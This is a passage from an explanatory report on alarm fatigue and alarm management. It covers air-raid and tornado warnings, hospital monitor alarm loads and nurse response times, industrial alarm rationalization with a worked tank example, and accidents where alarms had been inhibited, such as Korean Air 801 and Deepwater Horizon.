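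People could also follow the "rule of two walls" by staying indoors with at least two walls between them and the outside. Someone who does this at home hardly moves, so Van Dijcke and colleagues looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home and at phones that were travelling throughout the period. Response declined by almost the same amount in both groups. The travelling group is weaker evidence because it leaves out most people who stopped to take cover.

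Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested whether response had fallen because people had learned to distrust the alerts. If so, it should have fallen less where recent alerts had been more accurate. They divided the alerts into halves by the local share of false alarms over the previous 14 days and found a similar decline in both. Results were similar when they used 7 or 3 days.

Early in the war in Ukraine, people responded about equally whether their area had spent a lot of time under alert in the previous 21 days or only a little. Later, response fell more in the areas with more time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline, although they describe the fall as only marginally greater in these areas. If they are right, people responded less mainly because they had spent so long under alert, and not because earlier alerts had been false.

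But people can trust the alerts and still think their own risk is low. If a missile hits a city of a million people, the alert was correct, yet almost everyone in the city survives. After dozens of correct alerts, people may reasonably conclude that any one attack is unlikely to hit them. Comparing areas by their share of false alarms would not reveal this kind of learning. Van Dijcke and colleagues offer "normalization to risk" as another name for what they call alert fatigue.

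People responded more when the danger seemed greater. Response was about 50% stronger on days when the government had also warned the whole country of credible threats, and about half as strong 275 kilometres from the front line as right beside it. If people had merely stopped noticing the alerts, distance probably would not matter so much. The effect of the nationwide warnings is harder to interpret, because a new kind of message can also restore a response weakened by habituation.

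To estimate the effect on casualties, Van Dijcke and colleagues measured how casualties fell as movement after alerts increased early in the war. They then estimated that 8–15% of the civilian casualties in the later months would not have occurred if people had kept moving as much as they did at first. The range comes from different ways of allowing for changes in movement and in how deadly the attacks were. The estimate assumes that the early relationship between movement and casualties was causal and still held months later. It would be too high if more people had found safe places close by.

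Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that, even with this decline, people's response to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35–45% of the number recorded.

### Why the settings differ

| | Air traffic controllers | Tornado warnings | Air-raid alerts in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Radar shows both aircraft | People can see the weather, but may not see the tornado in time | Usually little or none before a strike |
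| Cost of responding | A look at the screen or an instruction to a pilot | An interruption to work, sleep or travel | Typically about an hour in shelter, again and again |
| Feedback | Controllers see whether the aircraft came too close | No official notice that a warning was false | News of strikes, but no measure of personal risk |
| Exposure | Alerts are a routine part of the job | About 13 warnings per county in five years in the Southeast | Frequent alerts over more than six months |

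Independent evidence probably explains much of the difference between controllers and the public, but it doesn't always prevent harm from false alarms. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* studied about 3,000 patients and tested two AI systems that mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Both detected every growth when tested alone, but only the one with fewer false alarms helped doctors find significantly more precancerous growths than they found without AI. The doctors could examine each marked spot themselves, so false alarms may have distracted them or used up their attention. The two systems may also have differed in other ways.

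Responding can also become harder with repetition. An hour in a shelter is harder to bear after a week of broken sleep than it was the first time, which could explain why Ukrainians who had spent more time under alert responded less, even if they still trusted and noticed the alerts.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. At the time, forecasters warned whole counties, although a tornado damages only a small part of one. In October 2007 they switched to areas drawn around the storm, and the average warned area shrank to about 40% of its former size, according to Cho and Kurdzo. Smaller areas spare many people an unnecessary warning, even when forecasters detect just as many tornadoes.

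Feedback can also reduce response if it shows people how often warnings are wrong. Many people in the Southeast seem to think their tornado warnings are far more reliable than they are, which may be one reason they keep responding. Controllers get much better feedback, but they also learn from it which alerts they can safely leave unanswered.

Differences in how often people receive warnings are the hardest to allow for when applying these findings elsewhere. A household that gets two or three tornado warnings a year has little chance to become habituated to them, so its response is a poor guide to what happens on a hospital ward. The San Francisco patient with the persistent irregular rhythm set off about 18 fast-heart-rate alarms every ten minutes, which is more than the number of tornado warnings a typical southeastern county had in five years.

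## Measuring the alarm load: hospital monitors

To tell whether a unit has alarm fatigue, a hospital needs to count the alarms, find out how many require action, time the responses, and identify the patients and settings that account for most of the alarms. The amount of noise from the monitors is not enough to go on. Reports of deaths show why these measurements matter, but they provide little information about any particular unit.

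### What reports of deaths can show

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (Sentinel Event Alert 50, 8 April 2013) lists 98 alarm-related events that harmed patients between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. The alert also cites 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports.

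One of the deaths it describes is that of a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. In the summer of 2010, his heart rate rose quickly and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded about an hour later, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain. He died several days later, after doctors withdrew life support.

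Reporting to the Joint Commission was mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns in its alert against drawing conclusions about how common such events are or whether they are increasing. The true numbers are probably higher, but "alarm-related" covers much more than alarm fatigue. The contributing factors the Commission counted included alarms that someone had inappropriately switched off (36), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25) and wrong settings (21). These add up to 112, so some of the 98 events had more than one factor.

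Some of those 36 cases may have involved fatigue, because a nurse may switch off an alarm that has sounded all day for no reason. But fatigue cannot explain cases where there was no alarm or staff could not hear it. The Joint Commission also calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but in a separate list of factors from outside its database, and it gives no number.

Later authors have often dropped these distinctions. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a 2021 study of patient monitors, states that the Joint Commission and the Food and Drug Administration attributed fatal alarm-related incidents to alarm fatigue.

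Even a detailed investigation may not settle the cause. Drew and colleagues describe another death in 2010, in which nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's cardiac arrest. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. Habituation would explain it, but the nurses may instead have been too far away to hear the alarms, or too busy to remember them.

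### Alarms per bed and per nurse

The simplest measure of alarm load is the number of alarms per bed per day. In the five San Francisco intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied, monitors produced 381,560 audible alarms in March 2013, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Dividing by all 77 beds would give about 160, so hospitals comparing rates need to use the same denominator.

They also need to agree on what counts as an alarm. The San Francisco monitors produced another 2.2 million alarms that appeared only as text on the screen. Including these raises the load to about 1,250 per bed per day. Drew and colleagues counted them because nurses notice the messages and have to decide whether to act. Some of the messages also matter for safety. "Artifact", for example, means the heart signal is noisy, and if the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms.

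Monitor records leave out alarms from other equipment. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms during 40 hours of observation in a Brazilian coronary care unit. Infusion pumps, ventilators and other devices produced 199 of them, so a count based on monitors alone would have missed nearly half.

The number of alarms each nurse faces also depends on staffing. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. On average, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds in the two larger departments and every two minutes in the rural one, a fourfold difference. The difference per nurse was smaller, with 17 or 18 alarms an hour in the larger departments and 10 in the rural one.

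If each alarm takes two minutes to answer, a nurse can answer at most 30 an hour, and a unit can compare its alarms per nurse with that limit. The San Francisco average is about eight audible alarms per patient per hour. A nurse with two such patients would get about 16 alarms an hour and need about 31 minutes to answer them all.

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time, or 21 minutes an hour, reacting to alarms. If we assume that each response takes two minutes, that is enough time for about ten alarms. But if a nurse can deal with an alarm by glancing at a screen for ten seconds, 30 alarms take only five minutes. A unit should therefore time a sample of responses before concluding that its nurses have more alarms than they can answer.

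### The share that need action

Hospital staff often read that 85–99% of alarms need no clinical intervention. The Joint Commission's alert gives this figure as an estimate and cites a spring 2011 magazine article from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American organisation that develops standards for medical devices. 24x7's *A State of Alarm* attributes the figure to experts convened by AAMI and several regulators. It summarises varied studies and does not come from one large count.

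The wording has also changed with repetition. The alert refers to alarms that "do not require clinical intervention", which can include correct alarms. The 2020 review calls them "false or clinically insignificant", and the 2021 monitor study gives 86–99.5% as the share of false alarms.

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a study by Lawless, published in 1994, in which staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days. They judged 68% false. Another 26% went off because staff were handling the patient or the equipment, and only about 5% led to a change in treatment. The figure for that week is therefore 68% if it counts only false alarms, but about 95% if it counts every alarm that did not change treatment.

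The best check on the range comes from Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016). They found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms, nearly all from single hospitals, and rated only four as having a lower risk of bias. The methods differed too much for them to calculate an overall average, but they reported the share of alarms that needed action in each setting:

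| Setting | Alarms that needed action |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | Less than 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20–36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3–13% |
| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |

The estimate that 85–99% of alarms need no action fits children's units well, but it is too high for the adult wards, where the figure was 64–80%. A hospital that applies the estimate to every unit could badly underestimate how many useful alarms it would lose by turning alarms off.

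Definitions account for some of the variation. *Improving Clinical Alarm Management* (2017) notes that "nonactionable alarm" had no standard definition at the time, and uses the term only for correct alarms that need no response. Paine and colleagues also include false alarms. A review summarized in AACN's *AJCC Article* found that only 5–13% of alarms were clinically relevant in most intensive-care studies, but the studies also defined relevance inconsistently.

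In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital to judge alarms more reliably. They filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. A research assistant classified each alarm, and a physician checked the result.

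| Alarm | Intensive care: correct | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: correct | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| All alarms about the patient's condition | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

Heart-rate alarms were the most accurate of the three types but the least useful. In intensive care, oxygen alarms were nearly 40 times as likely to need action as heart-rate alarms, even though they were more often false. A hospital that judged alarms only by accuracy would draw the wrong conclusion about which ones to keep.

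These percentages may not apply to the whole hospital, because Bonafide and colleagues first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms. The San Francisco figure of 88.8% false covers six types of heart-rhythm alarm, which made up only about 3% of the audible alarms. Drew and colleagues had funding from GE Healthcare, which made the monitors.

### How quickly staff respond

A unit that wants to detect alarm fatigue also has to measure how staff respond to alarms. Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

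They then compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours. They could use only alarms that came at least two hours after filming began, which left 647.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
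|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times were longer across the whole range when there had been more nonactionable alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or more in the group with the most alarms, which tracking only the median would have missed.

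The results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't establish it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or how ill each patient was. The group with the highest alarm exposure contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A nurse's absence could also cause both the high count and the delay. If a nurse spends an hour with another patient, nonactionable alarms accumulate in the first patient's room, and the response to any alarm there during that hour is slow.

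Only one other study in Paine and colleagues' review compared alarm load with response time. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and false alarms.

Bonafide and colleagues then ran a larger study at the same hospital, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. This time they could adjust for other factors, and according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours was no longer linked to response time.

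Response times varied with other factors. The adjusted median was 1.2 minutes for lethal heart-rhythm alarms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two. Nurses also responded faster if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, or if no family member was in the room. Those with less than a year's experience took half as long as the others.

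These differences look more like judgement than a general loss of attention. Nurses seem to have estimated how likely the patient was to be in danger, and a parent at the bedside could call for help. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses responded to those in less than a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct", and slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 patients.

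But 50 actionable alarms are too few to rule out occasional dangerous misses. Even if nurses answered all 50 promptly, they could miss about 6% of such alarms in the long run. Response times got slightly longer with each hour of a shift, which might reflect alarm fatigue or ordinary tiredness.

Data from the Swedish emergency departments are further evidence against a large effect of alarm load. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms on the monitor, and every additional 128 alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five more alarms an hour added a second. However, staff could press the button to confirm an alarm without assessing the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

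A slow response may also be harmless if the problem ends by itself. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so many had stopped before a nurse could have arrived. Nurses were more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer.

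The share of alarms answered can rise even if staff respond to no more of the actionable ones. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants care for mannequins in a simulator. Participants answered 69% of alarms when there were 18, and 87% when seven nonactionable alarms were removed, leaving 11. The number they answered fell from about 12 to between nine and ten. Both versions contained the same eight actionable alarms, so if the ignored alarms were all nonactionable, the response to actionable alarms did not improve. Hospitals should therefore report that response separately.

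### The patients and settings behind the load

A few patients often produce a large share of a unit's alarms. In the Dutch study, two of the ten infants accounted for 52% of the critical alarms. In San Francisco, the patient with the persistent irregular rhythm set off nearly as many alarms for the rhythm as for a fast heart rate. Together, these two kinds of alarm from one patient out of 461 made up about 8% of all audible alarms in the five units. They came at 211 an hour, so answering them at two minutes each would have taken seven nurses who did nothing else.

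Few beds have close to the average of 187 alarms per day. Bonafide and colleagues found between 10 and 1,430 alarms per filming session, with a median of 75. They excluded the patient with 1,430 alarms from their analysis, which makes sense for estimating a typical response time, but a hospital trying to find out where its alarms come from should start with patients like this one.

Sorting alarms by type can also show the effect of a hospital's choices. The San Francisco hospital had lowered the threshold for the fast-heart-rate alarm from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130, and had made the irregular-rhythm alarm audible, although the factory setting was a silent message. Both changes added to the noise from the monitor of the patient with 211 alarms an hour.

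The hospital had done the same with the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of beats from the lower chambers of the heart at a fairly normal speed. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of those alarms were false. Treatment guidelines advise against drugs even when the rhythm is real, and none of the alarms coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

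Breathing alarms may be the largest source of alarm noise, although researchers have studied other alarms more. In San Francisco, they averaged 79 per bed per day, and because the default settings made them audible, they may have produced around 40% of the sound. Drew and colleagues did not check how many were false, but they often saw a flat breathing signal from patients who were breathing adequately.

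### What questionnaires measure

Filming nurses is slow and intrusive, so many researchers ask them about alarm fatigue instead. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital for *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025). The average alarm fatigue score was 17.7 out of 36, which the researchers describe as moderate to high. Scores ranged from 5 to 28 and did not differ significantly with experience or days worked per month.

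Such a score can show that nurses find alarms exhausting, which is a good enough reason to reduce them, but not how many alarms they miss. Nurses cannot report alarms they never noticed, and they may not want to admit ignoring the ones they heard. A nurse who has stopped noticing alarms may not feel bothered by them, and so may get a low score.

The Dutch nurses did not think they received more alarms than they could handle, and most considered critical alarms clinically relevant. Yet the video showed that they entered the room within 90 seconds for only about a quarter of the alarms that sounded while they were out of it. Both results may be right, because a nurse can check a handheld device and reasonably decide not to go.

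*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) used self-administered questionnaires to study both alarm fatigue and care that nurses had left undone in Turkish children's and neonatal units. Someone who is exhausted or unhappy at work may give worse answers to both, so the answers could be correlated even if alarms did not cause the missed care.

The lack of an agreed definition also affects alarm fatigue scores. Most of the definitions that Michels and colleagues reviewed combine exposure to alarms, emotional strain and reduced response. If a hospital combines all three into one score, the score could improve because staff feel less strain, even if their response to dangerous alarms stays the same.

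## Deciding which alarms should exist: alarm rationalization

Once a site knows its alarm load, it has to decide which alarms to keep. Chemical plants, refineries and power stations do this through rationalization, a review of every alarm in a system to decide whether it should exist and, if so, what its threshold, priority and response should be. The review can remove correct alarms that better detectors would still raise, such as the San Francisco monitors' alarms for six fast heartbeats.

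An alarm is justified only if something is abnormal, the operator has a specific action to take, and there is enough time to take it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets out a similar test. A signal that doesn't meet these conditions may still be useful. For example, a message that a pump has started can go into a log or appear on a screen, but it should not sound an alarm.

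Plant engineers have to name in advance the action each alarm requires, whereas hospital researchers usually judge afterwards whether an alarm needed action. If the engineers can't name an action, the alarm should not exist. Even an alarm with a named action can be false most of the time, so the review also has to consider how often each alarm has gone off and why.

### Where the guidance came from

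Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, alarms came faster than the operators could deal with them. HSE later commissioned a survey of how chemical plants and power stations managed their alarms. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports the results and warns that poor alarm systems can cause operators to miss critical events, which had already contributed to several major accidents. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE's full research report concluded that Texaco's problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

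The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), uses the same terms as the latest standards and adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

The International Society of Automation (ISA) published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. It treats alarm management as a cycle that continues for the life of the plant. The international version, IEC 62682, followed in 2014, and its current edition is the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). ISA used the first international edition as the starting point for its own *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The American National Standards Institute's online store now labels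 the 2016 edition "historical", so a newer American edition may exist.

### The review, step by step

The company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities and who is responsible for what. Without one, different engineers may give similar alarms different priorities, or give a fault and its effects separate alarms of equal priority, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre.

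The company then lists the possible alarms. For a new plant, they come from hazard studies and engineering drawings. An existing plant has a database of alarms, but often no record of why each one exists. Operators can help because they know which alarms they routinely ignore.

A facilitator takes a team of specialists and operators through the list. For each alarm that passes the test, the team records its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response, the time available to respond, the threshold and the priority. A severe consequence or little time justifies a higher priority.

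Because a full review takes a lot of work, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant may start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the alarm load stays too high, or the priorities are badly out of proportion, the plant needs the full review.

Before making the changes, the team can apply them to the past month's records to see how many alarms the operator would have received. The changes then go through the plant's normal approval process, and staff keep measuring the alarm load afterwards.

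### A tank with four signals

Suppose a tank can hold 100 cubic metres of solvent. (The numbers here are invented.) Liquid flows in at 30 cubic metres an hour and a pump removes it at the same rate, so the tank normally stays about 60% full. If the pump stops, the level rises by half a percentage point a minute. At 95%, an independent device closes the inlet valve, which prevents an overflow but shuts down the unit that supplies the tank.

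The operator gets four audible signals: a high-level alarm at 85%, a high-high alarm at 93%, an alarm when the pump trips (stops because of a fault), and a status message whenever the pump stops for any reason.

The status message is the easiest alarm to remove. The operator has usually stopped the pump on purpose, so nothing is abnormal, and when the pump trips, another alarm already reports it. The team keeps logging the message but turns off its sound.

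The pump-trip alarm passes the test, because the operator should respond by starting the spare pump. But HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, suggests asking whether the action should be automatic. Starting the spare is simple and always right in this case, so the team programs the control system to do it. The broken pump still needs repair, so the notice of a trip goes to the maintenance staff. If the spare fails too, the tank level rises and the high-level alarm goes off.

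The high-high alarm fails the test because it comes too late. At 93%, the operator has four minutes before the inlet valve closes, but sending the flow to another tank takes eight. The latest workable threshold is

95% − (0.5 × 8) = 91%.

The team chooses 90%, which gives the operator ten minutes.

The high-level alarm should give the operator time to find and correct the cause of the rising level before the high-high alarm goes off. If this takes 15 minutes, the threshold can be no higher than 90% − (0.5 × 15) = 82.5%, so the team chooses 80%. It keeps both level alarms because they call for different responses. If the operator had to do the same thing at 80% and 90%, the second alarm would need another justification.

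| Record | High level | High-high level |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Both pumps stopped, outlet blocked or too much inflow | High level not corrected |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Level reaches 90% | Inlet closes and the supplying unit shuts down |
| Response | Find the cause and correct it | Send the flow to another tank |
| Time available | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Threshold | 80% | 90% |
| Priority | Low | High |

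The team then checks last month's records. The pump stopped 64 times, including four trips. The level passed 80% three times and 85% once, but never reached 90%. The old settings produced 69 signals: 64 messages, four pump-trip alarms and one high-level alarm. The new settings would have produced only three, because lowering the high-level threshold adds two alarms but removing the two pump signals eliminates 68.

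The record also helps with later changes. If an engineer raised the flow to 45 cubic metres an hour, the level would rise by 0.75 points a minute after the pumps stopped. The high-high alarm would then leave less than seven minutes for a response that takes eight, so its threshold would have to change. If someone switched off the spare pump's automatic start, the pump-trip alarm would have to be reinstated.

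The automatic inlet valve also matters, because without it the operator's response to the alarm would be the last protection against a spill. Human Factors 101 quotes HSE advice from 1997 that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm. Without the valve, the operator would also count as part of the safety system under the HSE's *Control systems*.

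### How many alarms are acceptable

The IChemE Safety Centre gives these targets, mostly taken from EEMUA 191 and the two standards:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (EEMUA: fewer than 10) | More than 20 |
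| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | No figure |

These figures apply to large plants with central control rooms, and other sites may need different ones. One alarm every ten minutes is six an hour, or 144 a day, of which about seven should have high priority. A San Francisco nurse with two average patients gets about 16 alarms an hour.

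The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some experimental support. In a study described in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, more than 30 students at Louisiana State University learned to use a pipeline simulator. Researchers measured how quickly they acknowledged alarms and began to correct the problem, and how accurately they responded. Performance was about the same at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the alarms began to queue up, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* reports a similar experiment and recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

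A second study tested professional operators at up to 30 alarms in ten minutes. *How many alarms can an operator handle?* points out that these operators faced fewer highest-priority alarms than the students had, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable.

These experiments do not support the much lower target of one alarm in ten minutes, since the students did just as well with ten alarms in that time. The target may still be sensible, because people may manage a rate in a simulation that would exhaust them over a 12-hour shift. The IChemE Safety Centre reasons that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. If operators handled alarms strictly one at a time, the target rate would keep them busy all the time. In practice, they can deal with one alarm while waiting for the reading from another to recover, so the target is a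 rough judgement.

How alarms are split between priorities is also a matter of judgement. High-priority alarms stand out only if most alarms have a lower priority, but this does not show that giving 5% of alarms high priority is better than giving it to 3% or 10%.

The target for the ten most frequent alarms can conflict with the aim of having fewer alarms. For the top ten to make up less than 1% of the load, more than 1,000 different alarms must have gone off. Even the 5% limit requires at least 200. A small, well-designed system could miss the target because it has few alarms.

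The total number of alarms may matter even when the share of useful ones stays the same. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* reports an experiment in which the alarm rate affected how well people detected alarms, but the share of relevant alarms did not. The rate may affect what people notice, while the share of true alarms affects whether they decide to respond. That share had a large effect in Manzey and colleagues' experiments.

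### What the projects achieve

There is little independent evidence on how well rationalization works, and most of it concerns alarm counts. Guy's *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (2016), an engineering student's dissertation, examined two companies and estimated that they could reduce their alarm rates by 30%. The *Synopsis* of a 1997 conference by Honeywell, which sells control systems, lists plants' own reports, including one on a programme to reduce "alarm activity" at the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

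A lower alarm count does not show that operators respond better to the alarms that remain. Applying new alarm settings to old records has a similar limitation, because the operators might have behaved differently with fewer alarms.

Researchers can measure more useful outcomes. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, in Chemical Processing, describes a simulator study in which researchers recorded operators' workload and how much excess gas the plant burned off between the first alarm and when the operator identified the problem. A plant could also compare missed alarms and unplanned shutdowns before and after a review, but serious accidents are too rare for one plant to measure a change in them.

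### Silencing alarms instead of repairing them

Engineers can often fix an alarm that keeps going off needlessly. If a tank's alarm is set at 80% and the level hovers there, the alarm may start and stop dozens of times. A deadband prevents this by keeping the alarm active until the level has fallen to, say, 78%. A short delay prevents momentary spikes from triggering the alarm. Inhibiting the alarm is quicker, but it also removes the real warnings.

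On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Guam's radar system had a warning to alert controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had inhibited it except in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, to stop frequent nuisance alerts. That ring is less than 4% of the area within 55 miles.

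The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces how this happened. Staff at Guam prepared the change in 1993, and it took effect in February 1995. It was reportedly meant to last only until someone found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. A report in July 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, yet the next version of the software, in April 1996, had the same setting.

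According to the investigators' findings, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the warning would have gone off about 64 seconds before the crash, long enough for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. The investigators treated the inhibition as a contributing factor. They gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach, and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. The controller was not watching the flight either, so the warning would have had to get the controller's attention first.

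The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, ending a "temporary" inhibition that had lasted 30 months. New settings only partly fixed the original problem, reducing the nuisance alerts to about 18 a day. Some control systems let an operator "shelve" an alarm, which suppresses it for a limited time and then restores it automatically. A similar limit at Guam would have made staff reconsider the inhibition each time it expired.

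In April 2010, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Fox News' *Rig Worker Fire Alarm System on Gulf Rig Disabled Before Oil Spill* reported a technician's testimony that the crew had inhibited the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives a different account. The crew routinely inhibited some gas detectors, which then reported gas on the control panel without sounding an alarm. The general alarm was manual, so someone on watch had to set it off.

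Several gas alarms did reach the bridge that night. Procedure called for the general alarm once two or more detectors had gone off, but the officer on watch sounded it only when the explosions occurred. "It was a lot to take in," the officer later testified. Shutting down the engines might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area, but nobody on the bridge did so. No training or procedure told the crew when to shut them down, so the gas alarms lacked a fully defined response. That probably mattered more than the inhibited detectors, since the bridge did not act in time on the alarms it received.

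The inhibited detectors were still part of a wider problem. The crew had also bypassed a system that automatically cut off electrical power, and the chief electrician had heard it had been bypassed for five years. An audit seven months before the explosions had found that "no single person could account for which alarms, etc. were overridden".

### Rising priorities and added alarms

Priorities tend to rise over time. At the two companies Guy studied, high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the limit in the standard. The risk of blame probably encourages this, just as it encourages overly sensitive thresholds. Lowering a few priorities one at a time may not help, because operators need to compare priorities across the whole system. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a full review in such cases.

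Plants also tend to add alarms after accidents and hazard studies. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* argues that the safety culture that developed after the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England contributed to the alarm overload at the Texaco refinery 20 years later. *No Need for Alarm?*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, says that modern control systems make it easy to add alarms, and that companies increasingly cite alarms as protection when they have to show that a plant is safe.

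New alarms that may each seem reasonable can together add a lot to an operator's workload. If a hazard study adds 300 alarms and each goes off once a week, the operator gets about 43 more a day, or 30% of the daily target. Daily averages also understate the worst case, because a single fault can push many readings past their thresholds within minutes.

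## Handling alarm floods: Three Mile Island and after

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, often defined as more than ten in ten minutes. If alarms went off independently, at the industry target of an average of one every ten minutes, a flood would happen by chance about once in 1,900 years. Real floods are far more common because alarms share causes. When a pump stops, the tank before it fills, the pipe after it loses pressure, and equipment cooled by the flow gets hotter. Each change can set off an alarm, and automatic protection may then stop other machines, which have alarms of their own.

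A plant's record in normal running therefore gives little idea of what an upset will be like. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) gives these figures for one control console at an Ohio oil refinery, where a fire killed two employees on 20 September 2022:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms an hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms |
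|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| July (restart after a shutdown) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

On 19 September, only one ten-minute period had more than ten alarms. The next day, the average alarm rate was 27 times as high. Reviewing alarms one at a time does not prevent such a surge, because 50 alarms that are each justified can still go off together.

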